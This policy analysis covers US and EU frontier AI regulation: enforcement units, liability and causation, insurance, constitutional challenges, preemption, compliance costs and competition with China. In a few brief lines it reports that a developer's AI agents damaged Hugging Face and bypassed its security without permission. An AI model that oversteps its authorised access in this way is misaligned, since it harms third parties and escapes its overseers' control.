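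New York cannot enforce the RAISE Act until 1 January, but on 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. The unit will lead enforcement of the Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) says that it appears to be the first state enforcement team to focus solely on AI, and that it is still hiring lawyers. In September, James had urged people who work in AI to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity.

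New York's registration portal is open. A spokesperson declined to give details of how the state would act against a company that failed to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help review companies' frameworks, which should make weak ones easier to spot.

Other states have so far preferred general consumer law. At least eight had sued OpenAI over harm to chatbot users before California did. Thirteen new attorneys general take office in January, and Legal 500 expects more investigations in 2027.

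### What a victim has to prove

Lawsuits by injured people and companies are a second way to make carelessness expensive, and they do not depend on a regulator noticing the problem. The frontier laws do little to help these lawsuits. The New York and Illinois acts explicitly create no private right to sue over a breach, and only California's attorney general can recover penalties under SB 53. All three laws leave ordinary liability law in place, so a victim can still sue a developer for negligence and use its breach of its own safety framework as evidence.

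Causation is the hardest part to prove. In the earlier example, thieves used a laboratory's stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers. Suppose the attack cost the hospital $40 million. The hospital must show that the thieves used this model, although the records of what they did are on the thieves' machines. It must also show that the laboratory was careless with the weights and that the attack would probably have failed without the model.

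Suppose experts agree that thieves with a freely available model would have had a 60 percent chance of succeeding. The harm would then probably have happened anyway, so under the usual rule the hospital gets nothing. If the chance were 40 percent, the hospital would recover the full $40 million. Over many attacks like the first, the laboratory would never pay, although its carelessness caused about 40 percent of the damage. As open models improve, laboratories will escape liability in more cases.

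A court could instead award damages in proportion to the added risk, which would give the hospital $16 million. American courts rarely do this, but there is a precedent for relaxing the rule when proof is impossible. In 1980 the California Supreme Court let a woman harmed by a drug her mother had taken sue several manufacturers, because nobody could tell whose pills her mother had bought. Each manufacturer would be liable according to its market share.

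New York's law states that nothing in it stops a developer from arguing that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, by contrast, covers software and lets a court presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. The developer can rebut the presumption. Member states must apply the directive from 9 December 2026. It covers injury to people and damage to private property, so it would not cover a hospital's own business losses.

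Causation is much simpler to prove when a developer's own AI agents do the damage, as they did to Hugging Face, because no outside criminal is involved and the developer holds the records. Liability is therefore likely to work better against accidents inside laboratories than against misuse by outsiders.

### Insurance and safe harbours

Lawsuits also fail to deter when the harm could exceed everything a company owns. Suppose that skipping the month of testing raises the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. The expected harm is $1 billion, so a firm that had to pay for all of it would not skip the test to gain $300 million. But if the firm could pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt, its expected loss would be $200 million, which is less than it would gain by skipping the test.

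Compulsory insurance can make skipping safety tests more expensive than running them. If the law required another $20 billion of cover, and the insurer raised its price by $200 million for a firm that had not tested, the total cost of skipping would be $400 million and the firm would test. This works only if the insurer finds out that the firm has not tested. Otherwise the policy compensates more victims without affecting the firm's decision. An insurer has good reason to send in its own experts, because it loses money if it misjudges the risk.

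American nuclear operators share liability for serious accidents. Each plant must carry $500 million of private insurance, and after a serious accident all the operators would contribute to a pool that brings the total to over $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that total. With five to ten frontier developers, a pool of the same size would cost each of them roughly $1.6–3.2 billion after a disaster, which the largest could afford but a start-up could not.

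Insurers might not sell such cover. They have no history of AI disasters to base prices on, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Legislators could begin by requiring a smaller amount of cover and raise it as insurers learn to price the risk.

Developers often ask for a safe harbour, a rule that protects them from some lawsuits if they meet a stated standard. California's SB 813 and Ball's certification proposal both offered one. The best argument for it is that liability can discourage testing, because a developer that tests thoroughly creates more documents that a plaintiff's lawyer can use against it than one that tests little. Under a safe harbour, the developer can use thorough testing as a defence.

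However, a company with full protection from lawsuits has no financial reason to do more than the standard requires. American courts normally treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care rather than proof of it. In 2008 the Supreme Court barred most lawsuits over the design of medical devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review, but in 2009 it allowed a patient to sue over a drug whose label the FDA had approved. The device ruling relied on a clause in the statute that overrode state requirements, so Congress would have to say in the text of an AI law whether federal approval blocks lawsuits.

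A narrower protection would keep most of the benefit. A developer that passed a demanding outside assessment could be exempt from punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish reckless conduct. It would still have to compensate its victims, and it would lose the exemption if it had hidden a test result from the assessor.

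## Limits set by constitutions and by the division of powers

A developer can challenge a safety duty in court by arguing that the legislature had no power to impose it. American companies can claim that a law forces them to speak, takes their trade secrets, is too vague to obey or denies them a hearing. They can also claim that the wrong body is exercising the power, because Congress has displaced the state's law or because a private auditor is doing an official's job. The strength of each objection depends on how the law is designed.

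### Forced disclosure and free speech

American courts treat a law that makes a company publish information as a regulation of its speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that a judge may apply:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
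- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising, is the most lenient. It allows forced disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

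Businesses used to expect *Zauderer* review for most factual disclosures. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion is a controversial subject. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has since blocked two more of the state's laws under strict scrutiny. One made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation, and the other made online services report the risks they posed to children. Courts have also thrown out compulsory cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the danger. This makes AI disclosure laws harder to defend, because scientists disagree about catastrophic risk too.

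The first test for AI is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve topics. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. He concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his order.

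The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and the judges appeared sceptical of the company's case, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). The court had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A ruling would bind federal trial judges in California but not in New York or Illinois.

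A Ninth Circuit decision of 9 November on greenhouse gases is more informative about frontier laws than the xAI case has been so far. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because these figures are facts about the company. Under strict scrutiny, it found that the duties to report emissions by suppliers and customers and to report climate-related financial risk were probably unconstitutional. The judges said the risk reports forced companies to make predictions and value-laden judgements on a contested subject, within a framework the state prescribed.

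The decision is preliminary, and the vote was 2–1. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the dissenting judge would also have blocked the emissions reports, reasoning that company figures don't become commercial speech just because investors find them useful.

Neither court was considering SB 53 or its copies, so the last column of this table is a prediction.

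| Duty in the state frontier laws | Closest ruling | Prospect in court |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, contact details, intended uses | A company's own emissions (allowed) | Good |
| Results of tests the developer has run | A company's own emissions (allowed) | Fairly good |
| Public summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Climate-risk reports (blocked) | Doubtful |
| Safety framework on ten listed topics | Content-moderation reports (blocked) | Uncertain |
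| Confidential incident reports to officials | Ordinary reports to regulators | Good |

California would have good arguments for the doubtful items. SB 53 requires a developer to disclose information about its own product and how it assesses dangers, not its opinions on political questions. In the content-moderation case, the judges also suggested that a state could make a company publish policies it already had, and most leading developers had frameworks before the law required them.

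Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, so under strict scrutiny the dispute would be over whether a disclosure law is narrowly tailored. A judge would ask whether the state could get the same protection while compelling less speech, for example through confidential reports. The Ninth Circuit said California could have regulated emissions directly instead of making companies write about climate risk. The equivalent for AI is requiring developers to test models or protect their weights, which regulates conduct rather than speech. Legislators chose public disclosure partly because it seemed the modest option, but on tailoring it is easier to challenge than a testing mandate with confidential results.

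Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements and to tie each disclosure to the product. A law could ask which tests a developer ran, on which version and with what scores, and leave the overall verdict on risk to officials. It could also require the developer to still send a risk summary to the state in confidence if a court blocks its publication.

Licensing raises a different free-speech problem when a developer wants to publish a model's weights. Courts are hostile to rules that forbid publication without official permission, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held, in a case about export controls on encryption, that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A government could reply that weights are different because people don't read them to exchange ideas, as they do with source code. No court has settled the point. A licence for hosted models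 is legally safer, because selling access to a model is a service. For open weights, Congress could adopt the safeguards that the Supreme Court required for film censorship in 1965, when it insisted on a quick decision and made the censor go to court to justify a ban.

### Trade secrets and vague wording

xAI also argued that AB 2013 takes its property without compensation. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI's Trade Secret Defense* (2026). Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret. But xAI had not described its secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains. Another developer could fix that by filing the details under seal, so the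 claim may return.

The main precedent is a 1984 Supreme Court case about a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency disclose safety data submitted by pesticide makers. The Court held that disclosure could amount to a taking of property only for data submitted while the statute promised to keep it secret. Legislators should therefore decide at the start which records officials may publish, and avoid promising more secrecy than they intend to keep.

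SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all let developers redact trade secrets, which leaves companies little basis to object. AB 2013 has no such clause. Inspection is also safer than publication, because trade secrets stay secret when auditors must keep them confidential. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have let developers impose reasonable security protocols on auditors.

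A law is unconstitutionally vague if people can't tell what it requires. xAI objected that AB 2013 defines neither "dataset" nor "data point". Bernal answered that xAI had used "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint, and that a list of topics clarified the phrase "high-level summary". He also refused to consider problems that other developers might have, because xAI had challenged the law only as it applied to xAI.

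A law that makes companies follow their own plans is hard to challenge as vague, since the companies wrote the plans. The benefit-against-risk test that the FRONTIER Act sets for IVOs is easier to challenge. A developer facing penalties of $1 million a day could fairly ask how much benefit offsets how much risk. The Commerce Department could address this by publishing rules and worked examples before any penalties begin.

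### Hearings and jury trials

Constitutional due process entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes something valuable from it. Courts decide how much process is enough by weighing the company's loss, the chance of a mistake and the government's need to act.

In an emergency, the government can act first and hold a hearing afterwards. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop dangerous surface mining at once, partly because a mine operator could get a quick decision on whether to lift the order. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders follow that pattern. The AI Kill Switch Act is more open to legal challenge because it treats the Secretary's silence as a refusal and sets no end date, although the company can go to court. The Fable 5 directive came without a hearing or published reasons, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*,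 says it gave Anthropic "no due process".

In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose penalties for fraud in its own tribunal, because the defendant had a right to a jury. An AI statute that let the Commerce Department fine developers without going to court would be open to the same challenge, at least where the breach resembled fraud, such as lying about a test. Requiring the government to sue in federal court would avoid the problem but slow enforcement.

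### Private verifiers and arbitrators

Several designs rely on private bodies to judge developers, but the Constitution limits how much power Congress can give those bodies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set working hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law, under which industry boards proposed prices and a public commission approved or changed them. In 2025 the Court likewise upheld a telephone subsidy fund run by a private company, because the FCC kept control of the decisions.

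The FRONTIER Act's IVOs look safe by this test because only the Secretary of Commerce can stop a model, as does the Illinois auditor, who only reports. Senator Cantwell's framework would be more vulnerable if an auditor's refusal alone kept a model off the market. Congress could fix this by letting the developer appeal to an official who must reconsider the evidence and can overrule the auditor.

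American pesticide law lets one company rely on safety data that another produced, in return for payment, and sends disputes over the price to binding arbitration. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld the scheme, although courts could review an award only for fraud or similar misconduct. The ruling is a helpful precedent for compulsory arbitration over how an AI laboratory and an evaluator should divide computing costs, since the arbitrator would have much the same role.

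In the United States, letting an arbitrator make rules for a whole industry can be unconstitutional. A 2008 law told Amtrak, the national passenger railway, and a federal agency to write performance standards that would affect freight railways, with an arbitrator to settle any disagreement. A federal appeals court in Washington struck the scheme down in 2016 because Amtrak had a commercial interest in the standards and the arbitrator would not be appointed in the way the Constitution requires for an official with such power. The standards survived only after the court removed the arbitration clause in 2018. Arbitration avoids both objections if it only settles terms between two parties above a legal minimum, but probably not if it sets the minimum itself.

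### Who may legislate

Congress can regulate frontier AI through its power over interstate commerce. The states have a general power to protect their residents, but a state law must not conflict with federal law, discriminate against other states' businesses or burden interstate commerce too heavily.

In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms it affected were in other states. California can therefore probably attach safety conditions to models that companies offer to Californians, wherever they train them. New York would have a weaker legal case for regulating a model that a company trained in Texas and never offered to New Yorkers.

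The EU's AI Act rests mainly on the Union's power to harmonise its internal market. Member states have little room to add their own safety rules for general-purpose models, and the European Commission alone enforces the Act's rules for those models. National security remains the responsibility of the member states.

### The fight over preemption

Congress has tried several times to preempt state AI rules, that is, to override them with federal law. A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. Supporters of the moratorium shortened it to five years, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it.

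In December 2025 President Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. The order told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over these laws, and told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and put conditions on some broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force needs existing legal grounds to sue. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross makes it difficult to argue that the laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. Arguing that they conflict with federal law requires a relevant federal rule, and Congress has passed none on frontier safety.

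In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that the law violated the right to equal protection. Colorado has since replaced it with a more business-friendly law, so the lawsuit may have helped bring about the change without a final judgment. But SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 don't regulate discrimination, and the department does not appear to have sued over any of them.

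The June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It exempted generally applicable laws and laws on what happens after deployment. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a document from Rep. Trahan's office saying that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal standards. The draft would also have displaced AB 2013.

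Bullock thinks the draft would have reached much further than those laws. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", and he expects judges to look at a law's effect rather than its label. For example, in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that couldn't walk, because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do.

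By the same reasoning, a state that banned the sale of any model without a month of outside testing would struggle to defend the ban as a deployment rule, since a developer could comply only by testing before release. Bullock lists a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material among the laws the draft would almost certainly displace. The draft might also displace laws protecting children from chatbots, if companies could comply only by changing how they train a model.

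The preemption in section 9 of the July FRONTIER Act was not limited to weaker state laws. Trahan's November revision would set a federal minimum, displacing only less stringent state laws, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Democrats take over both chambers in January and will hold 30 governorships, so a broad ban on state rules now looks unlikely to pass, although Trump could veto a bill that leaves states free to regulate.

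### One national rule or a national minimum

Apart from the cost to companies of following several sets of rules, the best argument for a national rule is the federal government's greater capacity. Bullock points out that Illinois's law requires audits to follow "generally accepted" standards but gives no one explicit power to write them. The Commerce Department has written technical rules for decades and could define a proper audit. It could also demand better documents. xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing what Bullock calls a barebones framework, and the state has no realistic way to make it do more.

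The case for state regulation is that states have acted while Congress has not. The June draft copied some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. A federal ceiling would prevent further state laws, and Congress might not update its own rules as the risks grew. Bullock therefore considered the June draft harmful overall, although he thought it the best federal framework introduced so far. He would accept a trade in which Congress displaced state rules only on the subjects it regulated itself.

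A federal minimum preserves more of the benefits of both, but "less stringent" is hard to apply. The June draft would have required developers to report some thefts of model weights within 15 days, even if nobody was hurt. New York requires a report only after a theft leads to death or injury, but the deadline is then 72 hours. In the earlier example, engineers confirm a theft on 1 February 2027 and police link it to an injury on 3 February. The federal report would be due on 16 February and New York's on 6 February.

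New York's law defines incidents more narrowly than the federal law but sets a shorter reporting deadline. A judge who compared the two laws as wholes might strike down the deadline along with the definition. Congress should require courts to compare them duty by duty, which would keep the wider federal definition and New York's 72-hour deadline. It could also let developers file one report that satisfies every state, which would remove much of the duplication without weakening any duty.

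### Developers in other countries

A government's main leverage over a foreign developer is access to its market. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it, though open-source developers are exempt unless their models pose systemic risk. The representative keeps the documentation and answers the AI Office's questions. If it believes the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Office why. Officials therefore have a contact within the EU, but the Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the developer abroad.

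American courts also require a connection between a foreign company and the place where someone sues it. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that New Jersey courts could not hear an injured worker's claim against a British machine maker that had not aimed its sales at the state. A foreign AI laboratory that sells subscriptions to New Yorkers has a much clearer connection to New York, but one that only posts model weights on a foreign website may not. Congress could reduce disputes over jurisdiction by requiring foreign developers to name an American agent to receive legal papers, as foreign drug manufacturers already must.

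Regulators can struggle to collect fines from foreign companies. The Dutch privacy regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and was not subject to EU law. American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties, so the regulator can collect only if the company wants access to the regulator's market.

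Suppose a foreign laboratory faces a $60 million fine in a country where it makes $50 million a year in profit. Paying is worthwhile if it expects to stay for more than about 15 months. If it makes only $5 million a year there, it would need 12 years to recover the fine and would probably leave.

The state can still act against local companies that carry the product. In January 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed fines of up to $5,000 per user for app stores and hosting companies that kept distributing TikTok while its Chinese owner controlled it. That month, Italy's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company claimed it did not operate in Italy. Its app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but anyone could still download the weights of its main model.

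Orders like these can remove a foreign model from phones, cloud services and ordinary businesses, but making its developer test the model, report a theft or admit an inspector would require the cooperation of the developer's own government.

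## What binding rules cost and who bears it

Opponents of binding safety rules often say the rules would make a country's AI industry less competitive. The objection contains three claims: that compliance is expensive, that only large firms can bear the expense, and that foreign rivals will overtake the companies that comply.

### What compliance costs a frontier developer

The most direct official estimate comes from the Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 reporting rule. The department expected quarterly reports on training runs, security and test results to take 5,000 hours a year across the whole industry (Federal Register, 2024). It thought the rule would cover at most 15 companies, all well-resourced. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) calculates that this is about 333 hours per company, or $50,000 a year at $150 an hour.

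Trade groups told the department that the figure was much too low. The head of a cryptocurrency company guessed $570,000 to $815,500 a year, though her firm does not train frontier models. Rinehart warns that official paperwork estimates err in both directions. In 2018 Congress's audit office found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

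Even the highest guess is small beside the cost of a frontier model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, puts training programmes for this year's frontier models in the hundreds of millions of dollars each and gives projections of $1–3 billion for late 2027. For a $500 million programme, $815,500 is 0.16 percent of the cost.

Testing costs more than reporting. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment left out the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models because lawmakers added them later. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), from the non-profit The Future Society, estimated the cost of complying with a strict European Parliament draft of those duties. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it estimated about €644,000 for five extra staff over five months, €410,000 for outside evaluation and €360,000 for documentation and quality management.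 The total, about €1.4 million, is 0.07 percent of the €2 billion invested in the model. For a model a hundredth of the size, compliance would cost 1.34 percent of the investment.

These shares are probably too low. The investment figure includes the full price of chips that a company will reuse for later models, and outside testing has become more demanding since 2023. The Future Society wanted stricter rules and used the result to argue for them.

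To allow for this, the following example uses invented figures that are deliberately high. Suppose a company employs 50 compliance staff at $500,000 each, pays outside evaluators $2 million for each of four models a year, and spends $2 million on an audit. The total is $35 million a year, or just under $9 million per model, which is less than 2 percent of the cost of a $500 million training programme. The table compares the yearly total with the AI spending of the three companies from the section on coverage, assuming each had to meet all the duties.

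| Company | AI spending last year | Compliance bill as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | $9 billion | 0.4 percent |
| Start-up | $1.5 billion | 2.3 percent |
| Fine-tuning firm | $100 million | 35 percent |

Most of the much higher percentages in circulation describe other products. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of the cost of an AI system. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports a German government estimate of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year for a "high-risk" system, the Act's category for uses such as screening job applicants. That would be a serious expense for a small software company but negligible for a frontier laboratory.

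Developers would pay for some of the required safety work even without a law. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, an Oxford study of an earlier draft of the code, found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents for most of the safety measures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the finished safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". Both can be right, since different companies may follow different measures and none may follow them all. If so, the rules add the least cost for developers that already do the most.

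Delaying a release costs a developer far more than paperwork does. The example firm in the section on penalties gained $300 million by skipping a month of testing, more than eight times the $35 million bill. Legislators who want to keep costs low should therefore first check whether a rule delays releases.

### Several regimes at once

A company that sells worldwide has to satisfy several governments, and the extra cost depends on how similar their rules are. Suppose complying with the first government's rules costs $35 million a year. If two more governments copy those rules and each adds 5 percent of that cost, the total is $38.5 million. If each makes the company redo half the work, the total is $70 million.

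The US state laws are closer to the low-cost case. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a national standard in practice. Illinois's main addition is a yearly audit. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) describes the audit as a significant new obligation, while *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights) considers it "relatively modest" because it only checks compliance.

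Some state laws also include provisions for future federal standards. New York's new office can approve federal standards as an alternative for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* reports that developers can comply with the Illinois law by meeting "equivalent" federal standards. Neither provision will save developers money until Congress or a federal agency writes those standards.

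### Do rules favour large firms?

The best evidence that rules favour large firms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It covers almost every business that handles Europeans' personal data, including one-person app makers.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019 in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They found that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They estimate from an economic model that, in the long run, consumers lose about a third of the value they get from apps. The study relies heavily on the timing of the drop, so other changes in mid-2018, such as Google's removal of poor apps, could explain some of it.

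*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares European and American start-ups before and after the EU's data protection law took effect. Relative to the United States, weekly deals in Europe fell by 17.6 percent and the average deal shrank by 39.6 percent. The comparison controls for shocks that hit both regions, but it covers only the first months under the law, and it overstates the damage if investors moved money from Europe to America.

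Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began, websites cut their use of suppliers by 15 percent for EU visitors, and they dropped small suppliers more often than large ones. Concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect faded by the end of 2018 but lasted in advertising.

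High thresholds remove most of this problem for frontier AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's RAISE Act does not treat companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models as frontier developers. An app maker that would have struggled under GDPR has no duties under the Act. Without the thresholds, a company like the fine-tuning firm in the table could face a 35 percent burden, which could put it out of business. For a company that does reach the frontier, the cost of chips is a much bigger barrier than the cost of compliance staff.

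Smaller firms still face some disadvantages. The heavier state duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and a $35 million bill would be 7 percent of that. A company just below the threshold has a reason to delay a contract into the next year, although a fast-growing one would gain little by doing so. Small customers may also bear some of the burden indirectly. Baker Botts expects safety testing and incident reporting to shape future contracts between AI suppliers and their business customers, and a ten-person software firm has less power to negotiate those terms than a bank does.

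### The argument about China

President Trump's main objection to strict rules is that they would help China. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for slower development, Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). His allies dismiss the laboratories' warnings as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

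Trump took a softer position in November, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He told CBS that he didn't "mind guardrails" but opposed any regulation that would put the US in "a deep second position". His claim that China has no guardrails is wrong, because China has a filing system for public chatbots, although that system does little about catastrophic risk.

Trump's position on 19 November depends on which report of his speech in Shenzhen is accurate. AFP's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI* quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* has "robust" in place of "globalist". Only the AFP wording, which is limited to international regulation, leaves room for strict American rules.

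The risk that a rule would erase the United States' AI lead over China depends on the size of that lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI found in September 2025 that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. Both findings predate this year's strongest models, so the gap may have changed.

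Suppose the lead is seven months and a rule makes every American developer test each model for a month before release. If engineers start on the next model during that month, each release comes a month late and the lead settles at six months. If they have to wait until the test ends, a company that builds two models a year loses about two months every year, and the lead disappears in three and a half years. Trump's argument is therefore much stronger against rules that stop development than against rules that delay a release.

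Some rules would protect America's seven-month lead. Stealing an American model's weights would let a rival catch up at once, so requiring developers to secure them serves competitiveness as well as safety. A rival that trains its models on the outputs of American ones must wait for their release, so a rule that delays the release delays the rival too. The administration already regulates to stay ahead. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for advanced AI chips at data centres in five countries, to stop Chinese companies from using American computing power offshore.

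Supporters of regulation also reply that foreign sellers have to comply. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the state laws in effect reach every major developer in the world. A Chinese laboratory therefore can't use lighter rules at home to win Californian customers. But if it stays out of the American market, it can sell in Indonesia without following California's rules, while its American competitor still bears the cost of complying. Market rules also don't cover a model that a government keeps for its own military.

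Mutual recognition, in which governments accept each other's inspections, would lower costs for companies that sell in several regulated markets. American and European regulators already rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. A similar arrangement for AI might let a developer submit one evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute to both American and European regulators. Mutual recognition requires similar tests and trust in the other government's testers, so it would be of little use with China for now.

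Parallel commitments could include China. Each government would bind its own companies under its own law for as long as the other did the same, and neither would answer to an international regulator. Xi Jinping called this summer for more "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", according to AFP. He and Trump agreed in September on a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't require companies to test anything. Neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors into its laboratories, so the first commitments would have to cover things a rival can check from outside, such as whether a released model refuses to help with biological weapons.

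### Why some developers ask for rules

On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national requirements on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting that would bind it and its competitors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, argued that AI was already speeding up AI research, that technical work inside individual laboratories would not be enough, and that people would not adopt systems they distrusted. He wrote that the rules should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and not to start-ups.

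OpenAI held a different position 18 months earlier. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) reports that the company asked the federal government to override state AI laws, saying they risked "bogging down innovation". Axios (2025) reported that the leading companies stopped asking for regulation that spring and began to talk about beating China. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Lehane was lobbying states to pass safety laws "that the industry can live with", hoping Congress would later adopt them nationally.

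On the generous reading, a developer asks for a common rule because being careful alone would put it at a competitive disadvantage, like firms A and B in the first section. Anthropic gave this reason when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, warning that laboratories could otherwise face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. OpenAI's request also includes duties that would have applied to its own failures, such as notifying anyone whose security a company's models bypass without permission, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Lehane says the recent jump in capabilities led OpenAI to reconsider some California bills it had not previously endorsed.

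Sceptics think a developer that expects regulation wants to help write it. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, notes that OpenAI opposed a California law before pushing to toughen it. She argues that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy* accuses AI companies of trying to "work the refs".

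Tobacco regulation is a precedent for rules that favor a dominant company. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that gave the FDA power over tobacco. Rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because its limits on advertising would make it harder to take customers from the leading brand. The law still gave the FDA real powers, so a rule can be worth having even if it benefits a company it regulates.

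Whether a company wants national rules to be a minimum or a maximum is better evidence of its motives than its general support for regulation. A developer that mainly fears careless rivals should accept a national minimum that states can exceed, whereas one that wants predictable, limited duties will ask Congress to override the states. Lehane now says that common rules should not mean "freezing requirements in place", which is closer to a minimum than OpenAI's 2025 position. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts. That may be necessary to win Republican votes, but it would also relieve Anthropic of duties it has publicly supported.

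### The EU's delay

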